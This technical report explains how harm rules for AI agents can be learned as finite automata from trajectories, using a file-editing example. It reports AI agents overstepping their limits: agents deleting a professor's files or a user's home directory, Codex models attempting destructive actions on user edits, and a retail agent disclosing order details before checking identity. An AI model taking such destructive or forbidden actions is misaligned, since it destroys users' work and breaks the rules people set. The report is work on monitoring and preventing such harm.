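# Learning automata from trajectories as readable models of what an agent must avoid

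## What it means to describe harm with an automaton

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states. It starts in one of them, and each symbol in a sequence moves it to the next. Engineers have long used automata to design and analyse computer systems, and the field of grammatical inference studies how to learn them from examples. This approach can be applied to AI agents by collecting records of what an agent did, marking the runs that went wrong, and inferring a small automaton that separates harmful sequences of events from harmless ones. A person can draw such a machine on paper and trace a run through it by hand, which is not possible with the weights of a neural network.

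Agents that work on files are a good example because they sometimes destroy people's work. A Claude agent whose task was to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026). The news site The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6, running without a sandbox, had in a handful of cases tried to overwrite a directory variable and instead wiped the user's whole home directory. OpenAI wrote in its system card for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the run. OpenAI then trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. Whether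 a command like "git reset --hard" does damage depends on what came before it, since it is harmless straight after a commit but can erase an hour of uncommitted edits.

### From a run to a trace

A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's states, actions and observations, in order, during one run. For a language-model agent, it can contain hundreds of steps, most of them irrelevant to any given rule. To keep only what matters to the rule, someone first chooses a finite list of named *events*, called the *alphabet*. A *labelling function* then turns each step of the trajectory into events, and the resulting sequence is the *trace*.

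*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines the labelling function as L : S × A × S → 2^P. It takes the state before a step, the action, and the state after it, and returns the set of events from the list P that are true at that step. The set can contain several events, but the file agent below needs at most one per step, and steps without an event add nothing to its trace.

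The labelling function can be a few lines of code or a whole model. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules that label a message with the tool's name if it contains a tool call, and otherwise with an action tag or a command word. On twelve public datasets, these rules give alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model because some tool results arrive as ordinary prose. Fixed rules take little compute and always give the same label for the same input, while a model can handle prose but may misread it. The automaton cannot represent anything the labelling function leaves out. In the GPT-5.6 incidents, the intended step was to overwrite a variable, so a labelling function based on the agent's intentions would have recorded no deletion.

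### The file agent

Suppose the agent works on a single document and its alphabet has four events: edit (e), back up (b), read (r) and delete the working copy (d). The agent must never delete the working copy while the newest edit has no backup.

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) can describe harm. It consists of an alphabet Σ of events, a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a transition function δ : Q × Σ → Q and a set F of final states. *Certifying DFA Bounds for Recognition and Separation* (2021) gives the same five parts but lets δ leave some transitions undefined. In this report, each event leads from each state to exactly one next state, and the only final state is "harm".

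| Current state | e (edit) | b (back up) | r (read) | d (delete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saved (start) | unsaved | saved | saved | saved |
| unsaved | unsaved | saved | unsaved | **harm** |
| harm | harm | harm | harm | harm |

The trace "ebd" moves the machine from saved to unsaved and back to saved, where it stays after the deletion, so the run is safe. The trace "brd" is also safe because the machine never leaves saved. The trace "ed" moves the machine to unsaved and then to harm. The trace "erd" also ends in harm, because reading a document doesn't preserve it. A DFA like this one, which enters a harm state as soon as the trace contains a harmful sequence and never leaves it, is a *harm automaton*.

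The traces "ebd" and "bed" contain the same three events and end with the same action. In both, a working copy and a backup are on the disk just before the deletion, but only "bed" loses an edit. A check that looks only at the delete command, or only at which files exist, cannot distinguish the two.

How much history such a check needs depends on how much the current state already records. A monitor that could compare the two files byte by byte, for example, would need no memory of the run. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, attribute the need for history to state descriptions that leave out too much. A constraint is "Markovian" if it depends only on the present state and action. Toro Icarte and colleagues solve the problem by pairing the environment's state s with the machine's state u. A reward that depends on history when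 only s is considered then depends only on the present pair (s, u). For the file agent, u records whether there is an edit without a backup.

Low and Kumar also measured how ignoring history affects performance. They trained simulated robots under constraints such as being outside a safety zone for no more than 15% of the last 20 timesteps, and compared controllers that received a summary of the past with controllers that did not. Those with the summary did better on three of the tasks: Walker, Hopper and Car-Circle. The controllers without it still performed decently on almost all the tasks, perhaps because much of the past can often be inferred from the present state. So order matters, but tests can overstate how well a memoryless check works.

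For language-model agents, the order-dependent rules tend to come from company policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail assistant that must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test, a customer asked to return a specific order, and the agent looked it up and disclosed its details without checking the customer's identity, even though a guardrail model was supervising it. The same lookup would have been fine after the identity check. Without guardrails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both now about a year old, conformed to such policies 77.4% and 83.7% of the time. Conformance rose to 100% when a program checked each proposed call against a formal version of the rules.

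The idea is much older than these agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) drew a two-state automaton for the policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Reading a file permanently forbids an action, whereas confirming an identity permits one. The file agent is slightly harder than either case, because each edit forbids the restricted action again and each backup permits it again.

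### Harmful prefixes

A *harmful prefix* is the beginning of a trace after which the rule counts as broken, whatever follows. The verification literature calls it a bad prefix. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines bad prefixes relative to a set L of permitted infinite sequences. A finite sequence x is a bad prefix if the combined sequence x·y lies outside L for every infinite continuation y. Any finite extension x·z is then also a bad prefix, because every infinite sequence that begins with x·z also begins with x and therefore lies outside L.

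This is why the harm state is absorbing, meaning that no event leads out of it. A backup made after "ed" saves nothing, so "edb" is as harmful as "ed". The trace "ed" is a minimal harmful prefix because neither "e" nor the empty trace is harmful. Whether "ed" counts as harmful is a modelling decision. If the system had a recycle bin and its designers regarded a restored file as no loss, "ed" would not be a harmful prefix, and the alphabet would need events for restoring the file and emptying the bin.

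Infinite sequences are an awkward fit for agents because their runs end. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) handles this by including both finite and infinite sequences and permitting exactly those with no prefix in a given set of errors. Under that definition, an unfinished run like "er" is permitted so far.

A harm automaton is usually called a bad-prefix automaton. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) distinguishes tight automata, which accept every bad prefix, from fine ones, which need only accept at least one bad prefix of every sequence that breaks the rule. The automaton in the table is tight. A version that accepted only one event after the deletion would still be fine in this technical sense. It would catch every offending run that continued for at least one more event, but too late to block the deletion.

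Some rules have no harmful prefixes. For example, no prefix can violate "Back up every edit eventually", because the agent may still make the backup later. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls a property bad monitorable if some finite prefix settles that it has failed, or if nothing can violate it. This rule meets neither condition. Schneider notes that adding a deadline turns such a rule into one that a monitor can enforce. Anand and colleagues instead treat the end of the run as an event called "done" and block it while any duty is unfulfilled.

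### The same rule as a formula and as a reward

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for statements about order in time. The catalogue Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* lists a template for "P does not happen after Q until R". With e for Q, b for R and d for P, and with only one event per step, it becomes:

G ( e → ( ¬d W b ) )

G means "always", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". W means "weak until", so ¬d W b holds if no deletion happens before the next backup, or if no deletion happens at all. The full formula means that after any edit, there is no deletion until a backup comes, and a backup need not come. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) explains how to read such formulas on finite runs, where "always" means up to the last event.

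One can also write the rule looking back from the deletion: whenever d occurs, either no edit has happened yet or a backup has happened since the last edit. This is closer to how a person would investigate a lost file. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that backward-looking formulas can express exactly what forward-looking ones can, and offer an exponential saving in computing the corresponding DFA.

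A reward machine, a state machine that outputs rewards, can express the rule with the same three states. It outputs −1 for a deletion in "unsaved" and 0 for everything else.

An automaton and an LTL formula work equally well for the file agent, but De Giacomo and Vardi recall that automata on finite traces can express strictly more than LTL formulas can. For example, a rule that allows deletion only after an even number of backups is easy to draw as an automaton but impossible to write in LTL. Real safety rules of this kind are hard to think of, so the difference may matter little in practice.

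### A rule, a prediction and a description of habits

People learn models from agent records for different purposes, which are easy to confuse. The harm automaton is a rule that classifies every possible trace as harmful or not, including traces the agent has never produced, regardless of how likely the trace is.

A prediction estimates whether a run has broken the rule or will break it. Suppose two agents have both produced "er", but one always backs up before it tidies the folder and the other seldom does. The harm automaton is in "unsaved" for both, while a good predictor would give them very different risks. Low and Kumar's safety model is a recurrent neural network that estimates whether a stretch of a run was safe. It outputs a log-probability of safety at each step, and the sum of these is the score for the whole stretch. They trained it on about 400,000 labelled trajectories per task,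 and it classified 97–99% of them correctly. However, the constraint isn't written anywhere in the model, so finding out what it is would require probing the network with examples.

A description of habits, or behaviour model, summarises what the agent usually does. Cho and colleagues build one by collecting all observed traces into a tree and merging the points that share the same last event. Every state of their machine is accepting, so it has no harm state. For the file agent, the method would give five states, one for each event and one for the start. That is two more than the harm automaton has, but the machine still cannot represent the rule. The traces "er" and "br" both end in a read, so they lead to the same state. If the records contain the safe run "brd" and any run beginning "er", the machine also accepts "erd".

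The method also drops transitions that occur only once in the records, unless a state has no other way forward. The model would therefore omit a single disastrous "ed" among a thousand runs, and the sequence would count as unusual, which happens to be useful. But if an agent deleted unsaved work every week, the model would include that behavior as normal.

These properties are acceptable in a model of habits. Cho and colleagues wanted to predict next steps and failed tasks. Using features taken from their automata's states, they ranked failing runs above successful ones with a score (AUROC) of up to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But task failure and harm are different, since the file agent can complete its task and still destroy an afternoon's edits along the way.

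### What four traces leave open

Suppose an engineer does want the rule and has only the four sample traces with correct labels: "ebd" and "brd" are safe, and "ed" and "erd" are harmful. The table above fits these traces, but so does a simpler rule, never delete before the first backup (¬d W b in LTL), which also needs three states. This rule wrongly forbids deleting a document that nobody has touched. Much worse, it permits "bed", in which the document is edited after the backup and then deleted.

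The first question is whether records of runs can determine the rule at all, and if so, what kind of records are needed. One labelled record of "bed" would rule out the impostor here, but an agent may go a long time without producing one, so the number of runs needed matters too. Errors can also leave no DFA that fits the data. If the labelling function misses the backup in "ebd", the data contain "ed" once as safe and once as harmful.

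A person who saw the wrong machine might not notice the error. "Back up before you delete" sounds sensible, and a tired reviewer could well approve it. In *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data*, Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues (2016) say that automata have several advantages for a human reader, including a graphical form and computations that one can follow step by step. They cite a state machine learned from a printer's control software, where visual inspection helped find bugs the developers didn't know about. But they also argue that interpretability depends on what the reader needs the model for and is not built into the model.

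## Inferring the automaton from labelled traces and from questions

The traces "ebd", "brd", "ed" and "erd" fit at least two different rules, so a method that returns a single machine needs an extra assumption or more data. State merging assumes that two histories are alike until a recorded trace shows that they differ. Dana Angluin's algorithm L\* gets more data by asking a teacher about unrecorded traces. Both methods rely on the same definition of a state.

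### What a state stands for

A *history* is the sequence of events so far. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, uw is harmful exactly when vw is harmful. For the file agent, "e" and "er" are equivalent, because reading the document does not change what a later deletion would destroy. But "e" and "eb" are not equivalent, because "ed" is harmful and "ebd" is safe.

According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states in full, a DFA can recognise a set of traces if and only if this relation sorts all histories into finitely many classes. Slides by Maler and Mens show how to build the smallest such DFA. Each class becomes a state, the class of the empty trace is the start state, and event a leads from the class of u to the class of ua. This works because equivalent histories stay equivalent after the same event, since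 a continuation w of ua is the continuation aw of u. The file agent's three classes are the states saved, unsaved and harm.

The definition covers infinitely many continuations, so nobody can check them all. If one continuation gets different verdicts after two histories, that proves the histories need different states, but no finite number of matching verdicts proves that they can share one, unless there is a limit on how many states the true machine has.

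### Merging states in a tree of traces

State merging begins with a *prefix tree*, in which each node is one history and two traces share a path until they first differ. The four traces give a tree with ten nodes. Since harm is permanent, every prefix of a safe trace is also safe, so seven nodes are safe: the empty trace, "e", "b", "eb", "br", "ebd" and "brd". The nodes "ed" and "erd" are harmful. The node "er" has no label, because we know only that harm had occurred by the end of "erd".

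The tree is already a DFA that fits the data perfectly. But *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that such a tree does not generalise to new traces. This one, for example, does not classify "bed". Merging nodes allows the automaton to generalise. It can also create loops, and Hammerschmidt and colleagues note that a machine with loops accepts infinitely many traces.

José Oncina and Pedro García published the best-known version, RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), in 1992. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes it by colouring the settled states of the machine red and their children that are not yet settled blue. The algorithm takes a blue node and tries to merge it with a red one. Each state of a DFA has only one successor per event, so if both nodes have a child under "b", for example, those children must merge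 too, and so on down the tree. If this puts a safe and a harmful history in one state, the algorithm undoes all of these merges. A blue node that cannot merge with any red node turns red.

*Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) gives pseudo-code that visits the nodes from shortest history to longest, and alphabetically within each length. On the file agent, this produces the following steps.

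| Merge tried | What it forces together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "b" with the start | nothing else | kept |
| "e" with the start | "ed" (harmful) and "ebd" (safe) | undone; "e" becomes a state |
| "br" with the start | nothing else | kept |
| "eb" with the start | "ebd" and "brd", both safe | kept |
| "ed" with the start, then with "e" | a harmful and a safe history | undone; "ed" becomes a state |
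| "er" with the start | "erd" (harmful) and "brd" (safe) | undone |
| "er" with "e" | "erd" and "ed", both harmful | kept |
| "brd" with the start | nothing else | kept |

The result is the correct harm automaton with one transition missing, because no record contains two edits in a row. A trace that needs this transition never reaches the harm state, so the learned automaton would classify "eed" as safe.

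That success was partly luck. Suppose the engineer lists the events as e, b, r, d, as in the harm automaton's transition table, and the algorithm follows that order. It then first tries to merge "e" with the start state. This forces "eb" and "b" together, and both are safe. It also turns "ed" into a deletion straight from the start state, which is wrong, but no record contradicts it because nobody recorded the deletion of an untouched document. The algorithm therefore keeps the merge, must give "b" its own state, and ends up with the impostor rule, which only forbids deleting before the first backup.

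The missing trace that matters most is "d", labelled safe. With that trace, the merge would fail because it would put "d" and "ed" in one state. With only "bed" added, the algorithm would have learned that an edit cancels an earlier backup, but it would still have forbidden deleting a document that nobody had touched.

A designer can also build more knowledge into the test. *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) treats RPNI as one case of a general procedure that merges states as long as the machine still passes some test. For a harm automaton, the test could require that the machine fits the labels and that no event leads out of the harm state. But more data doesn't always make the machine small. Cho and colleagues found that RPNI left tens of thousands of states on several sets of language-model agent traces.

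### Making the best-supported merge first

An early mistake matters because every merge limits the merges that can follow. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, describe right and wrong decisions as snowballing. Price's remedy, evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), scores each possible merge by the number of labels found to agree when the states are combined, then carries out the merge with the highest score.

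The competition tested such methods on random DFAs with roughly 64 to 512 states. Entrants received labelled strings and had to label 1,800 new ones with at least 99% accuracy, and the server reported only whether they had passed. They solved nine of the twelve challenge problems, leaving the three largest problems with the sparsest data unsolved. EDSM solved the 512-state problem with 60,000 training strings. In a later comparison on 1,000 random problems with 2,000 strings each, an older merging algorithm solved 26 and the reference version of EDSM solved 379. Small details had large effects. For example, one good version promotes every unmergeable node before it merges anything, and reversing those two steps raised the median error from 0.4% to 39%.

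EDSM still chooses the wrong merge for the file agent. Merging "e" with the start compares two pairs of labels, while merging "b" with the start compares only one, so in the red-and-blue version the wrong merge wins by 2 points to 1. Lang and colleagues estimated that if each comparison has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong merge, requiring ten comparisons per merge gives about 93% confidence that a whole 64-state machine is right. Under the same assumption, two comparisons would miss a wrong merge a quarter of the time.

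The 50% figure suits the competition, where the organisers labelled states by flipping a coin, but it is probably too high for harm. Most histories in an agent's records are safe, so two labels will usually agree even when the merge is wrong. If each comparison exposes a wrong merge only 5% of the time, about 135 comparisons are needed instead of ten. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* reports that people regard EDSM as the state of the art for learning DFAs from fixed data. But EDSM's record on random machines may not carry over to rules with one rare harm state.

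### Searching for the smallest machine

Greedy merging never undoes an early merge. A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints, can handle all the merges together. In an influential encoding that Marijn Heule and Sicco Verwer published in 2010, every node of the prefix tree gets one of k colours, each standing for a state. A safe node and a harmful node may not share a colour, and if two nodes share a colour, their children under the same event must share one too. The solver tries k = 1, then 2, and so on until it finds a colouring.

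The file agent's tree needs three colours. With only two, all the safe nodes would share one colour, including "e" and "eb", but deletion is harmful after "e" and safe after "eb". Three colours allow both the true rule and the impostor, so preferring the smallest machine doesn't distinguish between them.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, note that finding the smallest DFA that fits the data is NP-hard in general, although solvers can often find it in practice. They also describe how to use a question to reduce the remaining ambiguity. The solver returns two smallest machines that fit the data, the learner picks a trace that they classify differently, and someone labels it. For the true rule and the impostor, the shortest such trace is "d".

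### Records without labels

Many logs have no harm labels, but a learner can still compare which events tend to follow each state. The k-tails method, which Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman introduced in 1972, joins two states if the same sequences of up to k events follow both. With k = 1, it would join "eb", "er" and "br" in the sample tree, because a deletion is the only event that follows each. The resulting automaton could not distinguish the deletion after "er", which destroys an edit, from the other two, which do not.

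ALERGIA, by Rafael Carrasco and Oncina (1994), compares frequencies as well. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, explain how an extension of it works: the algorithm stores in the tree how often runs took each branch, and merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no difference in what followed them. Suppose an event followed f₁ of n₁ visits to one node and f₂ of n₂ visits to another. ALERGIA keeps the nodes apart if

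|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where α sets how strict the test is. Imagine 200 visits to "e" and 200 to "eb", with a deletion next in none of the former and 60 of the latter. The difference is 0.30 and the threshold at α = 0.05 is about 0.19, so the nodes stay separate. A careful agent thus reveals the line between saved and unsaved through its own habits. A careless agent that deletes 30% of the time in both situations gives this test nothing to find, and ALERGIA may merge the two states in the very case where the distinction matters most.

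Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, applied ALERGIA to an agent that breaks into deliberately vulnerable computers. A language model sorted commands and outputs into categories, and ALERGIA built a model with transition probabilities for each of twelve machines, using 20 runs per machine. In one case, after discovering that it could run any command as administrator, the agent took the direct route to success only 30% of the time. The researchers also gave a weaker model hints based on these learned models. Its successes rose from 3 to 17 out of 60 with the best of four ways of passing on the hints, and fell to 1 with the worst. This is good evidence that such models capture an agent's strategy, although they mark success and failure at the task rather than harm.

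Tappler and colleagues used the method for safety, but they supplied the safety rule themselves and learned only a model of the environment, a slippery grid world. Their system used this model to block actions that were too likely to break the rule.

### Asking about traces nobody has recorded

Angluin introduced L\* in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). The learner can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, it asks whether a single trace is harmful. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes an automaton and asks whether that automaton is correct. If not, the teacher returns a *counterexample*, a trace that the automaton misclassifies.

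The learner writes the answers in an *observation table*. Its rows are histories, its columns are continuations, and each cell records whether the row followed by the column is harmful. The upper rows hold histories that may stand for states, and the lower rows extend each of these by one event. Before proposing an automaton, the learner checks two conditions:

- The table is *closed* if every lower row matches some upper row. If one doesn't, an event leads to a state that the machine lacks, and the learner moves that row up.
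- The table is *consistent* if upper rows that match still match after any one event. If they don't, the learner adds a column that separates them.

For the file agent, the learner starts with the empty trace as its only upper row and only column. It asks about the empty trace, "e", "b", "r" and "d", and the teacher answers "safe" each time. All the rows match, so the first automaton has one state and labels every trace safe. *Review of Automaton Learning Algorithms with Polynomial Complexity* (Haneef, 2024) works through an example about strings of zeros and ones in which the first automaton similarly accepts nothing.

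The teacher rejects the automaton and returns "ed". The learner adds "e" and "ed" to the upper rows, which requires eight new membership queries: "ed" itself, "ee", "eb", "er", and "ed" followed by each of the four events. The table is now inconsistent because the empty trace and "e" have matching rows (both are safe), but adding a deletion gives "d", which is safe, and "ed", which is harmful. The learner adds "d" as a second column and fills it with ten more queries.

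| Histories | Verdict now | Verdict after "d" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty trace | safe | safe | saved |
| e | safe | harmful | unsaved |
| ed | harmful | harmful | harm |
| b, r, d, eb | safe | safe | saved |
| ee, er | safe | harmful | unsaved |
| ede, edb, edr, edd | harmful | harmful | harm |

The rows determine the transitions. For example, the row for "eb" matches the row for the empty trace, so a backup leads from unsaved to saved. The teacher accepts this automaton at the second equivalence query. The table has 13 rows and two columns, which makes 26 cells, but "d", "ed" and "edd" each fill two cells, so the learner asked 23 different membership queries.

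One of the 23 membership queries was about "eed", the trace missing from the state-merging data. L\* needed its label to fill a cell in its table, so it could not leave that gap. Eight of the queries were unnecessary for a harm automaton because they only extend "ed", and a learner given the rule that harm is permanent could have filled those cells itself. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues recall that, in general, the number of membership queries grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and the number of equivalence queries grows at most linearly.

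Existing libraries already implement these methods. LearnLib, a Java library listed in the package catalogue MvnRepository, implements L\* and several variants. The Python library AALpy covers both active learning and state merging; Cho and colleagues used its versions of RPNI, EDSM, ALERGIA and k-tails as baselines. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) cites a model of the version control system git that some of AALpy's developers learned by querying it. That case is close to the file agent. A newer algorithm, L#, works directly with pairs of histories that some continuation has already shown to be different. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) extends it to machines that need only separate two sets of traces, with any verdict allowed on the rest. That could suit traces such as "dd", where the agent deletes a file that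 is already gone and the verdict matters little.

### Who could answer

A person is the obvious teacher for membership queries about harm. Twenty-three questions are not many, but some of them are strange, such as whether it is harmful to delete an edited document and then back it up. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) lets the designer restrict questions to traces that can occur in the agent's environment. In experiments with a simulated teacher, this restriction also reduced the average number of labels needed beyond an initial sample of ten traces from 6.2 to 2.5.

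A simulator could also answer the learner's questions. A script can create a document in a sandbox, replay the events "e", "r" and "d", and check whether any edit is gone. The automaton is still useful because it identifies the state in which a deletion would cause a loss, while the script finds the loss only after the deletion. The simulator also lets the learner study harmful traces without anyone losing work. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) uses a probabilistic model of the system as the teacher. A calculation on the model classifies each trace as safe or unsafe by its risk, and L\* builds a monitor from the answers.

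Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to answer membership queries about a task in which a robot in a grid world had to avoid lava, reach a charging tile, and dry off between water and charging. The model read a description of the task, and for each query it wrote out its reasoning before answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The learner also had two demonstrations of the task. Allowing "unsure" clearly improved the results, because the model otherwise tended to invent an answer. L\* cannot record "unsure" in its table, so the researchers counted it as "no". Their SAT-based learner skipped those queries and did at least as well as L\* throughout. They suggest that L\* makes many queries about traces that matter little, and each query is another chance for a wrong answer. This is one small task with a model that is now several years old, so the ranking is suggestive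 at best. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) also addresses teachers that cannot answer every query.

In the same experiments, the model produced structures that looked random when asked to write out a whole DFA. That finding seems to be out of date. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had language models propose whole regular expressions, a notation equivalent to finite automata. A program compared each proposal with the target and returned strings on which the two differed. With this feedback and repeated repair, success on the hardest tasks rose from 3.2% to 38.1% on one benchmark and from 38.9% to 74.1% on another.

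### Replacing the equivalence query

Liu and colleagues could give exact answers to equivalence queries because their checking program had the correct expression to compare with, but usually nobody has written down a rule about harm before someone tries to learn it. Roy and Huang argue that non-experts can judge whether a given run is acceptable, but can't be expected to say whether a formal rule captures exactly what they mean. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) describes the ideal teacher as an "elegant mathematical abstraction" and warns against reading it as a guide to implementation.

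Some weaker questions are easier to answer. Angluin (1988) studied several in *Queries and Concept Learning*, including the subset query. For a harm automaton, this means the learner asks only whether everything the automaton forbids is harmful. A person could answer "no" by pointing to one harmless trace that it forbids, but "yes" is still hard to justify.

The usual substitute is testing, in which the learner draws random traces, obtains their labels, and treats any label that differs from the automaton's verdict as a counterexample. If an automaton gives the wrong verdict on more than 1% of traces, the chance that it passes n independent tests is below 0.99ⁿ, which drops under 5% at n = 299. This guarantee applies only to the distribution that the tests come from. If the traces are ordinary runs of the file agent, and one in 10,000 destroys an edit, the first automaton, in which nothing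 is harmful, would pass all 299 tests about 97% of the time. The guarantee would still hold, because the automaton's error rate on those runs is far below 1%.

Systematically testing short traces, called conformance testing, does much better here. There are only 21 traces of at most two events, and "ed" is one of them. Conformance testing can also give certainty if the engineer knows a limit on the number of states, because two different DFAs with m and n states always disagree on some trace of at most m + n − 2 events. If the true harm automaton has no more than three states, checking the 341 traces of up to four events would therefore prove the final three-state machine right. This guarantee depends on the limit being correct. If the true rule were that an edit is safe only after five backups, all 341 traces could fit a machine that is too simple.

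Roy and Huang's learner avoids equivalence queries. It lists every temporal formula within a size limit that fits the labels so far, which meant as many as 5.1 million formulas in the experiments. It then compares its current guess with the other candidates one at a time and asks the teacher to label a trace on which the two disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, and candidates that agree with the guess on every trace need no question. Across 36 target rules, the learner always found the right one when it compared its guess with all the other candidates. The method can succeed only if the right formula is within the size limit. The teacher in these experiments was a program that never mislabelled a trace.

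## Learning what is forbidden from safe behaviour alone

State merging needs records of harm, and methods that question a teacher need one who can recognise harm. Many engineers have neither the records nor the teacher. They don't want to wreck a colleague's document or crash a robot to get a training example, so their records contain only runs that went well. In 1967 E. Mark Gold, studying how a language can be learned from correct sentences, proved that correct examples alone cannot in general determine the rule behind them, however many there are.

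### Gold's argument

Gold treated a language as a set of strings. For the present purpose the strings are traces, and the language is the set of traces that a rule permits. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the logic of the proof, which needs four premises:

1. The learner receives an endless sequence of safe traces in any order. Every safe trace appears at least once, and no harmful trace ever appears.
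2. A learner is any procedure that turns the traces seen so far into a guess at the rule.
3. The learner succeeds if, for every candidate rule and every such sequence, it eventually settles on the right rule and never changes its guess again.
4. The candidates include an endless chain of rules, each permitting everything the previous one permits and something more. They also include a rule that permits whatever any rule in the chain permits.

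Harm automata satisfy the fourth premise. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the rule "no more than n deletions in a run" is a harm automaton with n + 2 states, and each rule permits more than the one before. The rule "allow everything" permits every run that any of them permits.

We can give any learner traces with at most one deletion until it guesses "no more than one", then add traces with two deletions until it guesses "no more than two", and so on, making sure that every possible trace eventually appears. If the learner always reaches the next guess, it never settles on the correct rule, which is "allow everything" because the sequence contains every possible trace. If the learner never reaches the guess "no more than n" for some n, we can keep giving it traces with at most n deletions, and it fails to learn that rule. So no learner can succeed on all of these rules.

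Johnson stresses that this holds for every learner, including one that prefers simple rules or takes account of expected traces that never appear. Labels would change the situation, because a single trace marked harmful refutes "allow everything". Gold called a stream of positive examples a "text" and a source that also identifies negative ones an "informant", according to his abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) states that his negative result for texts covers the regular languages, which are exactly the languages DFAs recognise.

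The theorem sets a strict standard, under which the learner must find exactly the right rule on every sequence, including perverse ones. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits every calculator but doesn't trouble anyone using one. A real log may be much easier to learn from than the sequence in the proof.

But even without a perverse ordering, the file agent's records don't identify the rule. The safe traces "ebd" and "brd" are consistent with the true rule, with "delete only after a backup", and with "allow everything". A safe trace can eliminate only rules that forbid it. The safe trace "d" would eliminate "delete only after a backup", but no safe trace can eliminate "allow everything", which forbids nothing.

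Gold's problem becomes easier if the learner may give several answers. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* studies learners that keep a list of guesses and succeed if the right rule is on it. For the chain of deletion rules, the two guesses "allow everything" and "no more deletions than the most seen in any run so far" are enough. Somebody would still have to choose between them, and "allow everything" gives no protection. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) mentions a different relaxation, by Peng and colleagues, in which the learner also sees the internal steps of the machine that accepts each string, but nobody has a record of such steps for a rule that exists only in people's heads.

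### The smallest model and the tightest one

Without harmful labels to force states apart, the smallest DFA that fits has one state and allows everything.

The tightest model, the prefix tree itself, instead forbids too much, because it permits only the recorded traces and their beginnings. It would block "ebrd" merely because the agent never read a document between backing it up and deleting it in the recorded traces. Automata built from unlabelled agent traces avoid this by merging states, but what they permit then depends on which states are merged.

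A compromise is to limit the number of states and choose the tightest machine within that limit. With four events and three states, one of them the harm state, there are at most 3⁸ = 6,561 transition tables. Gold's negative result does not apply to a finite collection, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes. When a safe trace appears, the learner discards every candidate that forbids it. Once all such candidates are gone, the rest permit everything the true rule permits, so the true rule is the tightest of them.

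That argument still depends on every safe trace eventually appearing. From "ebd" and "brd" alone, one of the tightest three-state machines permits any number of edits, then one backup, then only reads and deletions. It would never let the agent destroy an unsaved edit, but it would also stop the agent from reading a document it had just edited or editing one it had backed up. More varied records would make the machine more permissive, but an agent that never has a reason to delete an untouched document will never produce the trace "d".

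The limit on states is also a guess. With only two states, the same two traces again produce a machine that allows everything, because all four events occur in them and the single safe state has to allow them all. If the limit is too high, the machine can encode more of the agent's accidental habits as rules.

### The cheaper path not taken

Another way to break the tie is to consider what the demonstrator could have done instead. Suppose the job is always to edit a document that already has a backup and then remove the working copy. The quickest run is "bed", but the demonstrator always does "bebd". If the demonstrator dislikes unnecessary steps, a rule against "bed" would explain the second backup. The safe records then supply the harmful label that the engineer lacked with only four traces. This kind of inference is called *inverse constraint learning*.

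Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry turned the idea into a calculation in 2019, under the name maximum-likelihood constraint inference. They assumed that a demonstrator with reward function R and constraints C chooses a permitted trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Σ exp(R(ξ′)),

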